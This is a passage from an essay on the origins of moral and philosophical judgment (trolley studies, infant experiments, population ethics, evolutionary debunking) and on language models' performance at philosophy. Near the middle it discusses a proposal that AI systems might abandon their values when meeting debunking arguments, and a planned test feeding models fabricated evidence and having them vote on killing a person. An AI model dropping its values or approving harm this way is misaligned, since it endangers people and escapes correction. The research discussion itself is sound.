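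Mikhail argues that children couldn't learn such rules from what adults tell them, which is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument again. In 2016 Shaun Nichols and colleagues showed how a general learner might pick up a similar distinction, between causing harm and allowing it. Suppose a child hears about many people who caused harm but none who merely allowed it. The child could infer a narrow rule against causing harm or a broad rule against causing or allowing it. If the broad rule covers twice as many possible offenses, and the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each example doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule, so ten examples multiply them by 1,024. The child must be able to tell causing from allowing, but doesn't need innate moral rules. Nobody has shown that children learn the difference between means and side effects in the same way, though adults often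 scold children for what they meant to do and forgive them for accidents.

### Emotion and deliberation

The psychologist Joshua Greene offers a rival explanation. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones did. Greene concluded that people have two ways of reaching a moral judgment: a quick emotional reaction against violence at close quarters, inherited from our primate ancestors, and slower deliberation about harms and benefits. Pushing a man sets off the emotional reaction, whereas turning a trolley mostly doesn't, so people decide that case by deliberation.

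In a passage Mikhail quotes, Greene and a colleague describe this second capacity as "sophisticated abstract reasoning that can be applied to any subject matter". The 2013 comment denied exactly this kind of domain-general rationality. If Greene is right, specialized evolved mechanisms produce only some moral judgments, and people can override those judgments by reasoning.

Mikhail objects that the experiment's two sets of dilemmas differ in more than how personal they are. Of Greene's 25 personal dilemmas, 22 describe what a lawyer would call purposeful battery or murder, and two more involve rape. The impersonal ones are largely a mixture of theft, fraud, tax evasion and choices about risk. Violent crime is unsurprisingly more upsetting than tax evasion, and people may be upset because they have already classified the act as a violent crime. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system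 moral psychology*, acknowledge the general objection that a moral judgment requires people to work out who did what and with what intention. A complete theory probably needs both classification and emotion, because an emotion needs something to react to, and classifying an act as battery wouldn't by itself make anyone care about it.

In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested the role of emotion in moral judgment by studying six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important in emotion. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of killing one person directly to save several. They gave ordinary answers to impersonal dilemmas and agreed with everyone else that it was wrong to harm someone for selfish reasons. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, later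 work found that such patients also lack the usual change in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, before they approve of the harm. Healthy people with a stronger skin response approve of the harm less often.

Greene's theory predicts this, but two other findings complicate the explanation. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes the same patients playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they also tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by the outcome and ignore the intention. Mikhail's rules depend on intention, so perhaps the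 damage affects how the patients classify an act as well as how they feel about it.

Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, can have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage approved less often than healthy people of sacrificing one person to save others, and showed more emotional arousal.

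Koenigs's patients are the nearest human equivalent of the AI in the 2013 comment. Their general intelligence was normal, but a change in one part of the brain led them to some moral conclusions that most people reject. They agreed with other people about most cases. It isn't obvious that they were wrong about the others, because a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would agree with them. Greene similarly thinks we should put less trust in reactions that depend on whether we use our hands.

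### Helpers and hinderers

If people are born with a tendency to judge others morally, it might be visible in infants. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reported evidence that it is. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

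*Social Evaluation or Simple Association* pointed out that the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after receiving help, and suggested that infants might simply like whichever character they associated with bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes didn't point up the hill in these new displays, so infants may not have understood what it was trying to do.

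A much larger test did not find a preference for the helper. In 2025 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, published results from 37 laboratories and 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Only 49 percent chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object with no eyes, 56 percent chose the one that pushed it up. The infants watched videos rather than live puppets, which might have made the events harder to follow, but a preference as strong as the original one should still have appeared.

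In the same year, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reported that five-day-old babies looked longer at helping than at hindering in two experiments, and longer at one character approaching another than avoiding it in a third. Babies that young have had almost no chance to learn about helping. But they may look longer at an event without approving of it, and given the larger study, it would be wise to wait for other laboratories to repeat the result. In *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin, a co-author, discusses both how to reconcile the two findings and the recent difficulty of reproducing classic results in the laboratory, though not online.

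Even if infants do prefer helpers, the preference might not be a moral one. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out that an infant who sees one character help another may conclude that the two are close rather than that the helper is good. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* found no preference in monkeys on a version of the hill test, so it gives no sign of the ancient inheritance that makes the case for core knowledge of objects so persuasive.

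### Agreement across countries

Trolley verdicts are more consistent around the world than the infant results are between laboratories. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers from 70,000 website visitors in 42 countries. Overall, 81 percent accepted turning the trolley onto a side track, 72 percent accepted the loop and 51 percent accepted pushing the man. The order was the same in every country, but approval rates varied a good deal. People were less willing to sacrifice anyone in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that seeming like someone who would sacrifice a friend may be especially damaging there.

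Not every moral distinction is so widespread. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser reported in 2010 that people in a rural Mayan community judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, as Americans do, but didn't judge causing harm to be worse than allowing it. If the second distinction were part of an innate grammar, we would expect to find it there too. People may learn this distinction, or it may be an innate tendency that local customs can override.

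People's agreement on how to rank the trolley cases is reasonable evidence that they share a psychological process. As with Gettier's cases, though, they could have learned it, since every society has to discourage its members from attacking one another.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that moral philosophers' judgments about trolley cases are no more stable than other people's, despite their years of thinking about such cases. People who consider the footbridge first tend to condemn pushing the man and then, for consistency, to condemn turning the trolley as well. Those who consider the switch first usually approve of turning the trolley but still condemn pushing.

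The order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected the principles they accepted afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among those who had seen the trolley cases and another pair of cases in orders that encouraged them to judge the two cases in each pair alike, 28 percent said it was worse, compared with 70 percent of those who had seen both pairs in the opposite orders. Even among those with doctorates who specialized in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 29 and 62 percent. Many of these philosophers seem to have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

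The follow-up study, with 497 philosophers, confirmed only part of this. Order still changed verdicts on cases: among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two trolley cases alike when the switch came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering didn't reduce the effect. But order no longer changed views on double effect, which 59 percent endorsed after seeing the switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. The follow-up left out the other pair of cases that had strengthened the original effect, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but the large shift from 28 to 70 percent may not be typical.

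This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because if a philosopher's verdicts depend on which case they met first, their final theory might too. It also makes endorsed philosophy a less definite standard for an AI. But an AI's builders can give fresh copies of it the same two cases in both orders and see whether the answers change, which nobody can do with a single philosopher.

### Deriving the repugnant conclusion

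Philosophers reject the repugnant conclusion by intuition, but they can also derive it from principles. The total view, which ranks populations by their total well-being, implies it directly, and weaker assumptions also imply it. Suppose a life with well-being of 1 or 2 is barely worth living, and compare three populations.

| Population | Who is in it | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion |
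| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 1.99 trillion others at 1 | 3 trillion |
| Z | The same 2 trillion people as in A+, all at 2 | 4 trillion |

1. A+ is better than A. Everyone in A gains, and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+. The same people exist, but their average well-being rises from 1.5 to 2 and nobody is worse off than anyone else.
3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

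So Z is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who rejects this has to reject one of the three steps, and each is hard to give up.

One way to block the first step is to say that an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some critical level, such as 10. A life at 1 then counts as −9, so the extra people make A+ worse than A. But adding 100 people at 1 would count as −900, while adding one person in agony, at −100, would count as only −110. On this view, it would be better to create the person in agony than 100 people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved, in several theorems, that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find compelling.

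Some philosophers therefore accept the repugnant conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that most of us already live lives not far above the point where life stops being worth living, so Z would be less alien than it sounds. Michael Huemer defends the conclusion with an argument much like the one above. Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers signed a 2021 paper arguing that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, though not all of them accept the conclusion themselves.

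### Value, error or insight

If the reaction against the repugnant conclusion expresses evolved values, as the 2013 comment implied, it isn't clear how they evolved. None of our ancestors had to choose between populations of different sizes, and natural selection favors leaving more descendants, so an instinct to do that is unlikely to make people averse to an enormous population. More plausibly, the reaction is a by-product. When people compare A and Z, they may imagine living in each, and nearly everyone would prefer A. That is a sensible way to choose a life for oneself, and it probably draws on evolved desires, but it leaves out the 1.99 trillion people who exist only in Z.

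Huemer thinks the reaction is a mistake, partly because people can't imagine very large numbers. In a 1993 study, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If concern hardly grows when a number rises a hundredfold, we should expect people to undervalue 2 trillion slightly good lives. This fits Spelke's account of the rough sense of quantity that adults share with infants, although nobody has shown that the same system is responsible.

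There is a little evidence that reflection weakens the reaction. In nine experiments on population ethics with 5,776 participants, published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people cared about both the average and the total well-being of a population. Participants even preferred to add suffering people to a world where everyone was already suffering more, because this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged them to reflect, they gave more weight to the total. This gives Huemer some support, though few participants can have thought about the question for long.

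Derek Parfit thought about the conclusion for decades and still rejected it. He described Z as a world of Muzak and potatoes, and suggested that perhaps no number of dull pleasures could make up for losing the best things in life, such as great music and deep love. If so, the reaction is an insight into a loss that adding up welfare doesn't capture. Defenders of the total view can reply that the totals already include the value of music and love.

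Of these explanations, only the one about large numbers has much experimental support, and it doesn't explain why people can dislike trading great goods for many small ones even when the numbers are easy to grasp.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that the origin of our values is a serious problem for moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that they have more reason to help their own children than strangers. Realists have to say how this influence relates to the moral truth, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad:

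- If there is no relation, natural selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up correct.
- If there is a relation, it is presumably that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. But there is a simpler explanation of why people value their children. Those who did so took better care of them and left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they should.

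Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truths depend on what we value. On this view, it is no coincidence that our values are roughly correct. Charles Darwin wrote that if people had evolved to live like honeybees, unmarried females would instead think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Realists have several replies. David Enoch suggests that a third factor explains the match between our values and the moral truth. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection made us value survival, because creatures that valued it tended to survive, so our values point roughly toward what is good. Street objects that Enoch assumes a moral truth to explain how we could know any. Enoch can answer that we also have to trust our eyes to explain why they are reliable. But we have no independent way to check the belief that survival is good, as we do with eyesight.

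A different reply is that general reasoning can correct evolved values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines our belief that we should favor ourselves. They think the principle of impartial concern for everyone survives this argument, since natural selection is unlikely to have favored caring equally about strangers. In their view, we grasp the principle by reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things. An AI could presumably grasp it too, without any of our evolved feelings. Since impartial concern gives the extra people in Z as much weight as anyone else, it might lead the AI to accept the repugnant conclusion.

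This reply works only if humans have the domain-general rationality that the 2013 comment denied. A realist who accepts the comment's account of human philosophy therefore can't use it, and has little defense against Street. On that view, an AI that copied our mechanisms would copy judgments we had no reason to trust. Copying the mechanisms makes more sense for someone who agrees with Street that value depends on us.

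### Giving an AI evolved values

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask what such arguments mean for people trying to give AI systems good values. They compare a debunked value to a belief caused by a pill. If you learn that a pill made you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it.

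Giving an AI whatever values people happen to have may not avoid the problem. Dale and Saad argue that people may want their values to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. If people agreed to leave out the preferences of conscious AIs only because of an ancestral habit of favoring potential allies, an argument that debunks the habit would also undermine the decision. Street's view doesn't completely remove the difficulty either. If moral truth is what we would accept after full reflection, then any belief we would give up after learning about evolution is false even by our own standards.

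Capable AI systems will eventually come across debunking arguments, even if builders remove them from the training text, because the systems could work them out for themselves. A system that first met one after its release might abandon values it had seemed to hold throughout training. Training a system to accept every such argument would be worse than removing them, because anyone could then change its values with a clever story about their origins. Dale and Saad think builders should aim for an AI that changes its values too little rather than too much, and that lets people correct it, because responding badly to these arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, even though responding well wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous one safe.

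They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test it, they suggest giving three copies of a language model different moral views and showing them fabricated evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if any member votes no.

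The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it only one time in a thousand. Copies of the same model could easily share a weakness, and then the risk would be much closer to 10 percent. Letting the members talk may also make things worse. In 2025 Anita Keshmirian and colleagues had six language models consider moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. After discussion, every model became more accepting of directly harming one person to benefit others. Dale and Saad foresaw groupthink and suggested that members vote independently, which seems better.

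### The verdicts of language models

Language models have no evolutionary history of needing to avoid violence, but they are trained on a great deal of text by people with that history. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95 (1 is a perfect correlation). This suggests that a system can learn most everyday moral verdicts from text without copying the mechanism that produces them in people.

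Later studies found that models and people differ on harder cases. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a representative sample of Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. They could reject an action when asked whether to do it, but recommend the same action when asked whether to refrain from it.

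Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, because versions without that training didn't show them in the same way. So the biases probably came from how companies chose to train the models rather than from the models' lack of an evolved moral sense, and different training could presumably reduce them.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on trolley-style dilemmas, such as whether to save the young or the old. They found that a model's agreement with human preferences varied considerably from one language to another. People in different countries also disagree about such dilemmas, so no single set of answers would have matched everyone.

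A 2025 study is more worrying for anyone who wants an AI to learn human judgments from examples. Sarah Schröder and colleagues took moral scenarios on which models had matched people and changed a few words so that the meaning was very different. People's ratings changed accordingly, but the models' ratings stayed much closer to those for the original wording. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may handle such changes better. But "grue" would lead us to expect this pattern, and population ethics consists largely of unfamiliar cases.

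## How AI systems do on philosophical questions

Judging cases like the trolley problem is a small part of what philosophers do. They also write arguments and evaluate other people's arguments. Language models, which have no evolved mechanisms, now do both, and researchers have begun to measure how well.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

An early test used OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained it further on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for writing about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and then the model ten questions, and took four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

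Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from the model's 51 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80 percent. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

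This was a test of imitation. Dennett had published his opinions for about 50 years, so a model could sound like him by recombining them, and an answer could pass as his without being good.

### Judging arguments

There is no universally accepted way to grade answers about free will, but people who disagree about a theory can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this to test AI models. They collected 951 criticisms of short texts on subjects such as ethics and decision theory, rated them by hand, and compared their ratings with those of models from 2025 and earlier.

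One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One criticism of the argument is that its first premise, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a certain duty, already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because anyone can agree that she believes this without thinking that Bertie has the duty. Three experts gave the criticism overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better criticism is that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, introduces the moral claim, because accepting it includes accepting her moral beliefs. The experts rated that criticism between 0.95 and 1.

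Opus 4 seems to have matched the argument to a familiar objection, that an "ought" is hidden in the premises, without checking whether the objection applied. To avoid the error, it needed to distinguish reporting a belief from sharing it, which doesn't require a moral sense.

Newer models do better. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined a larger set of 1,461 criticisms with two other tests. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains, a model's score for judging arguments is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The criticisms make up 60 percent of the index and the other tests 20 percent each, which puts the highest realistic score at

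0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where 0 is the score for guessing.

A high score on the argument test means that a model's judgments match those of a few experts, mostly Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the criticisms. Another part of the index tests consistency, such as whether a model avoids assigning a higher probability to two claims together than to either one alone. Consistency is a reasonable requirement, but a theory that accepts the repugnant conclusion can be just as consistent as one that rejects it.

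The last part covers decision theory, including puzzles like Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking the closed box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The correct answer to what the theory recommends is therefore to take only the closed box, but philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether to follow the theory.

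Claude Fable 5 scored 98 percent on the 407 decision theory questions that have objectively correct answers. Guessing would score 40 percent, according to Epoch AI. The score leaves out another 130 questions about what a model thinks people should do in such cases, because nobody can say which answers are right.

### Writing philosophy

There is less evidence about how well models write philosophy. In a July 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Matthew Adelstein judges their answers to be better than those of most undergraduates and worse than those of doctoral students. This is one writer's impression, but it fits what some editors report. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco wrote that the papers that looked AI-written to him tended to go on for pages without saying much, or had other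 serious problems. However, good AI-written papers might not make editors suspicious, so these reports may mostly describe the bad ones.

The first *AI Philosophy Competition* should provide better evidence. Entrants submitted essays on any philosophical topic by the end of October 2026, and a committee that includes Greco, David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will announce the results at the end of January. AI has to write most of each essay, but people may guide it, so a brilliant winning essay wouldn't prove that a model can do philosophy by itself.

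### Proofs and proposals

Models have made much faster progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026 people used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People can therefore know that the proof is correct without trusting the model's judgment or even understanding the proof.

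In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 68 percent for preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferences on these pairs 77 percent of the time.

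Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Nearly every other model was also close to chance, including Opus 5, the best model on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

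The test may explain part of the gap. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals address the same question, models seem to focus too much on how directly each one answers it. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote very little before choosing and couldn't search the web.

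But models fall short of people on other professional work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Missing mechanisms or missing feedback

The 2013 comment suggests an explanation for this contrast: models lack the evolved mechanisms people use to make judgments. The main alternative is that models lack feedback on philosophical arguments. Companies now train models partly by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then strengthening the reasoning that led to correct answers. This works well for mathematics and computer code, but no program can check an argument about free will.

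Cooper and Oesterheld found some support for the second explanation in 2025. Having models reason at length before answering barely changed how well they judged criticisms. Claude Opus 4.1's error rate fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Random ratings had an error rate of 0.173. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over. The evidence is mixed, though. *ArgBench* (2026), which covers 46 tasks that involve arguments, found that judging an argument's quality was the hardest skill for models, but that step-by-step reasoning was the best way to prompt them for it.

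The contrast between proofs and proposals can't decide the matter, because questions with checkable answers also tend to require the least intuition. A better test is to compare tasks that people could have evolved to do with tasks that they couldn't have.

| Task | Could evolution have prepared people for it? | Can anyone check the answers? | How models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving new theorems | Hardly | Yes | They have solved famous open problems |
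| Working out what a decision theory recommends | Hardly | Yes | 98% correct |
| Everyday moral verdicts | Probably | Only against other people's verdicts | Very close to people's average ratings |
| Comparing AI safety proposals | Hardly | Rarely, and only years later | 60%, against 77% for researchers |

Models come closest to people on everyday moral verdicts and fall furthest behind on safety proposals, a subject no ancestral human had to think about. If models struggled because they lacked evolved mechanisms, they should have the most trouble with everyday moral verdicts. The researchers' advantage on safety proposals more likely comes from years of seeing which projects succeed, which would make it one of the trained intuitions that De Cruz distinguishes from everyday ones.

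I think this favors the missing-feedback explanation, but the amount of text could also explain part of the pattern, since people have written far more about everyday morality than about how to choose a safety project. And if Mercier and Sperber are right that people evolved to judge one another's arguments, that skill might also help them judge proposals, and models would lack it.

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, although nobody has added anything like an evolved mechanism to the models. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on judging arguments around mid-2027. If something essential were missing, we would expect scores to level off well below the ceiling, and they haven't yet. Models also reason more carefully and avoid some mistakes when they are first shown a few rated examples, so they already had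 part of the ability.

People lack feedback in philosophy too, and partly make up for it by relying on one another. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) points out that publication in a leading journal is evidence that an argument is good, because experts have examined it. Their review helps only as long as they can follow the argument. In a podcast for Forethought, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether people could tell that an AI had become better at philosophy than any human.

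Adelstein is fairly optimistic that an AI could find true answers without feedback. People seem to know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Natural selection favored intelligence because it helped people reproduce, and their ability to know such things and do philosophy was a by-product. An AI trained on mathematics and science could gain this ability in the same way. But Adelstein admits that careful reasoning might only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, so an AI that started with the wrong intuitions might keep them.

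### Learning from people who already had the intuitions

Models' performance in philosophy so far is confounded by their having learned from human writing. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan writes that every current language model encodes something like a copy of the world's philosophical literature. The people who wrote that literature had whatever mechanisms evolution gave them. So the success of language models shows that a system can learn human judgments, but not that a mind with no human input would reach them.

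Models can produce new phrases. Shanahan couldn't find many of the more striking ones from his conversations with them anywhere on the internet. But these phrases can still express familiar intuitions, and models pick up intuitions that nobody set out to teach them. *Davinci the Dualist* (2023) tested the tendency to think of the mind as separate from the body, which Avicenna's argument about the man in mid-air relies on. People thought that a person's thoughts were less likely than other traits to show up in the brain. GPT-3 made the same distinction, but only about a sixth as strongly. Its more capable successor, GPT-3.5, had a much stronger bias.

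Researchers could test whether a model can reach a philosophical judgment independently, rather than learn it from philosophers, by training it only on old text. In 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text written before a chosen date, the earliest being 1913. Gettier published his cases in 1963, Foot described the trolley in 1967, and Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in 1984. If the 1913 model's answer to Gettier's ten-coins case were that Smith lacks knowledge, it couldn't be repeating what philosophers have written about Gettier. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet.

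Another way is to train models on modern text with one topic removed. The clearest such study is about grammar. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase of this type from a training set of about 100 million words. Models trained on the remaining text still tended to score the correct form higher than variants such as "a five beautiful days". They did this less well when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days". So the models reached a judgment that was absent from their training text by generalizing from related ones that were in it.

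Removing a topic from the training data can also leave a model ignorant of it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for several models. The models did little better than chance on questions about that subject but were about as capable as before on others. But nobody can work out how a virus spreads just by thinking, which is how philosophers hope to reach their conclusions. It would be interesting to know whether a model trained without any population ethics would object to the repugnant conclusion.

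Neither method would remove human judgment altogether. Novels and letters are full of people deciding who knew what and who was to blame, and a model could extend those decisions to Gettier's cases as Misra and Mahowald's models extended grammar. An experiment without human influence would need something more like AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games. For example, researchers could put artificial agents in a simulated world where they depend on one another for information, and see whether they come to trust a witness more than a lucky guesser. Asking such agents about population ethics would be much harder, because they would need a language to answer in, and teaching them ours would bring human judgments back in.

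### Specialized parts that form in training

A network that starts without specialized parts can develop them. Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single network trained to recognize both faces and objects largely separated the two tasks by itself. Disabling the parts that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and the opposite happened when they disabled the parts that mattered most for objects.

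Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialized for language in 18 language models, with a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They compared the models' internal activity for real sentences and for strings of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded more to the sentences. Disabling those units badly damaged the models' use of language, while disabling randomly chosen units didn't. They also looked for units that specialize in reasoning or in understanding people, and found them in some models, but the models differed a great deal.

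A component can be specialized without being domain-specific. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described components called induction heads. When a word recurs in a text, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict what came after it. If "Aunt Dahlia" appeared on the first page, the model becomes more likely to predict "Dahlia" after the next "Aunt". Induction heads form during a short period early in training and work on text about any subject. They resemble the device Sperber described that draws conclusions from any "if" statement.

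These findings are further evidence that a specialized part needn't have evolved, but they don't show that human mechanisms develop through learning. A network may see far more faces than a baby does, and its designers chose the tasks. Because designers choose the tasks, an AI's parts might also specialize in different things than ours do. Dobs's network came to process faces separately because its training included recognizing them, but no company trains a model specifically to judge populations.

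### Whether a philosopher has to be conscious

Some philosophical questions might require a kind of experience that an AI lacks. Adelstein considers the objection that only a conscious being could understand consciousness well enough to learn what it is, and that an AI unable to feel pleasure or pain might not see why pleasure is good and pain is bad. This objection could be right even if people reasoned about everything with one general-purpose mechanism, so it doesn't depend on massive modularity.

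Adelstein replies that an AI that learns from human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions whether or not it is conscious, and that current models already produce the judgment that pointless, intense pain is bad. Adelstein also replies that if some questions do need a conscious thinker, people could build conscious AIs and ask them.

The reply that an AI can learn from human writing works for familiar cases. A person who has never seen color can learn from others that orange is more like red than like green. But that person couldn't say how a newly discovered color compares with the others if nobody had described it, and an AI that had only learned what people say about pain might likewise be unable to judge an experience no human has had. The AI could at least predict what people would say, which helps if the aim is endorsed philosophy, but if the aim is correct philosophy,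 it would be relying on their testimony.

Building conscious AIs would require knowing which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions those AIs were supposed to help answer. It would also be hard to justify creating a being that can suffer in order to get its judgment on whether suffering is bad.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness in 2017 that would also help with the training confound. Researchers would keep an AI from learning anything about consciousness, then see whether it could readily understand ideas such as a mind leaving its body or surviving death. Today's chatbots can't take the test because their training text is full of descriptions of what it is like to be conscious.

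## Ways of giving an AI human-like philosophical judgment

Language models have picked up some human philosophical judgment as a side effect of learning from human writing. People who doubt that this will be enough for unfamiliar questions have proposed more deliberate methods. Each method assumes something about where human judgment comes from, and would fail in its own way if that assumption were false.

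### Copying what evolution built

The 2013 commenter on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* proposed copying people's evolved learning mechanisms. These are hard to identify, and psychologists who have studied cheat detection for more than 35 years still disagree about whether people have an evolved mechanism for it. If people instead learn from one another how to spot cheats, there is no evolved design to copy, and engineers who started from a list of problems our ancestors faced would build a mechanism that no human has. Even with a correct list of mechanisms, they would still have to decide which to leave out, such as whatever makes children think rocks exist for a purpose.

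A more recent proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, uses evolution to define human values rather than as a blueprint for a mind. An AI meant to learn human values needs to know what "human values" means. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known answer, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It is hard to tell whether working this out would produce a single answer. Evolutionary psychology offers testable explanations of what people value and why, and it predicts when their instincts will fail because conditions have changed.

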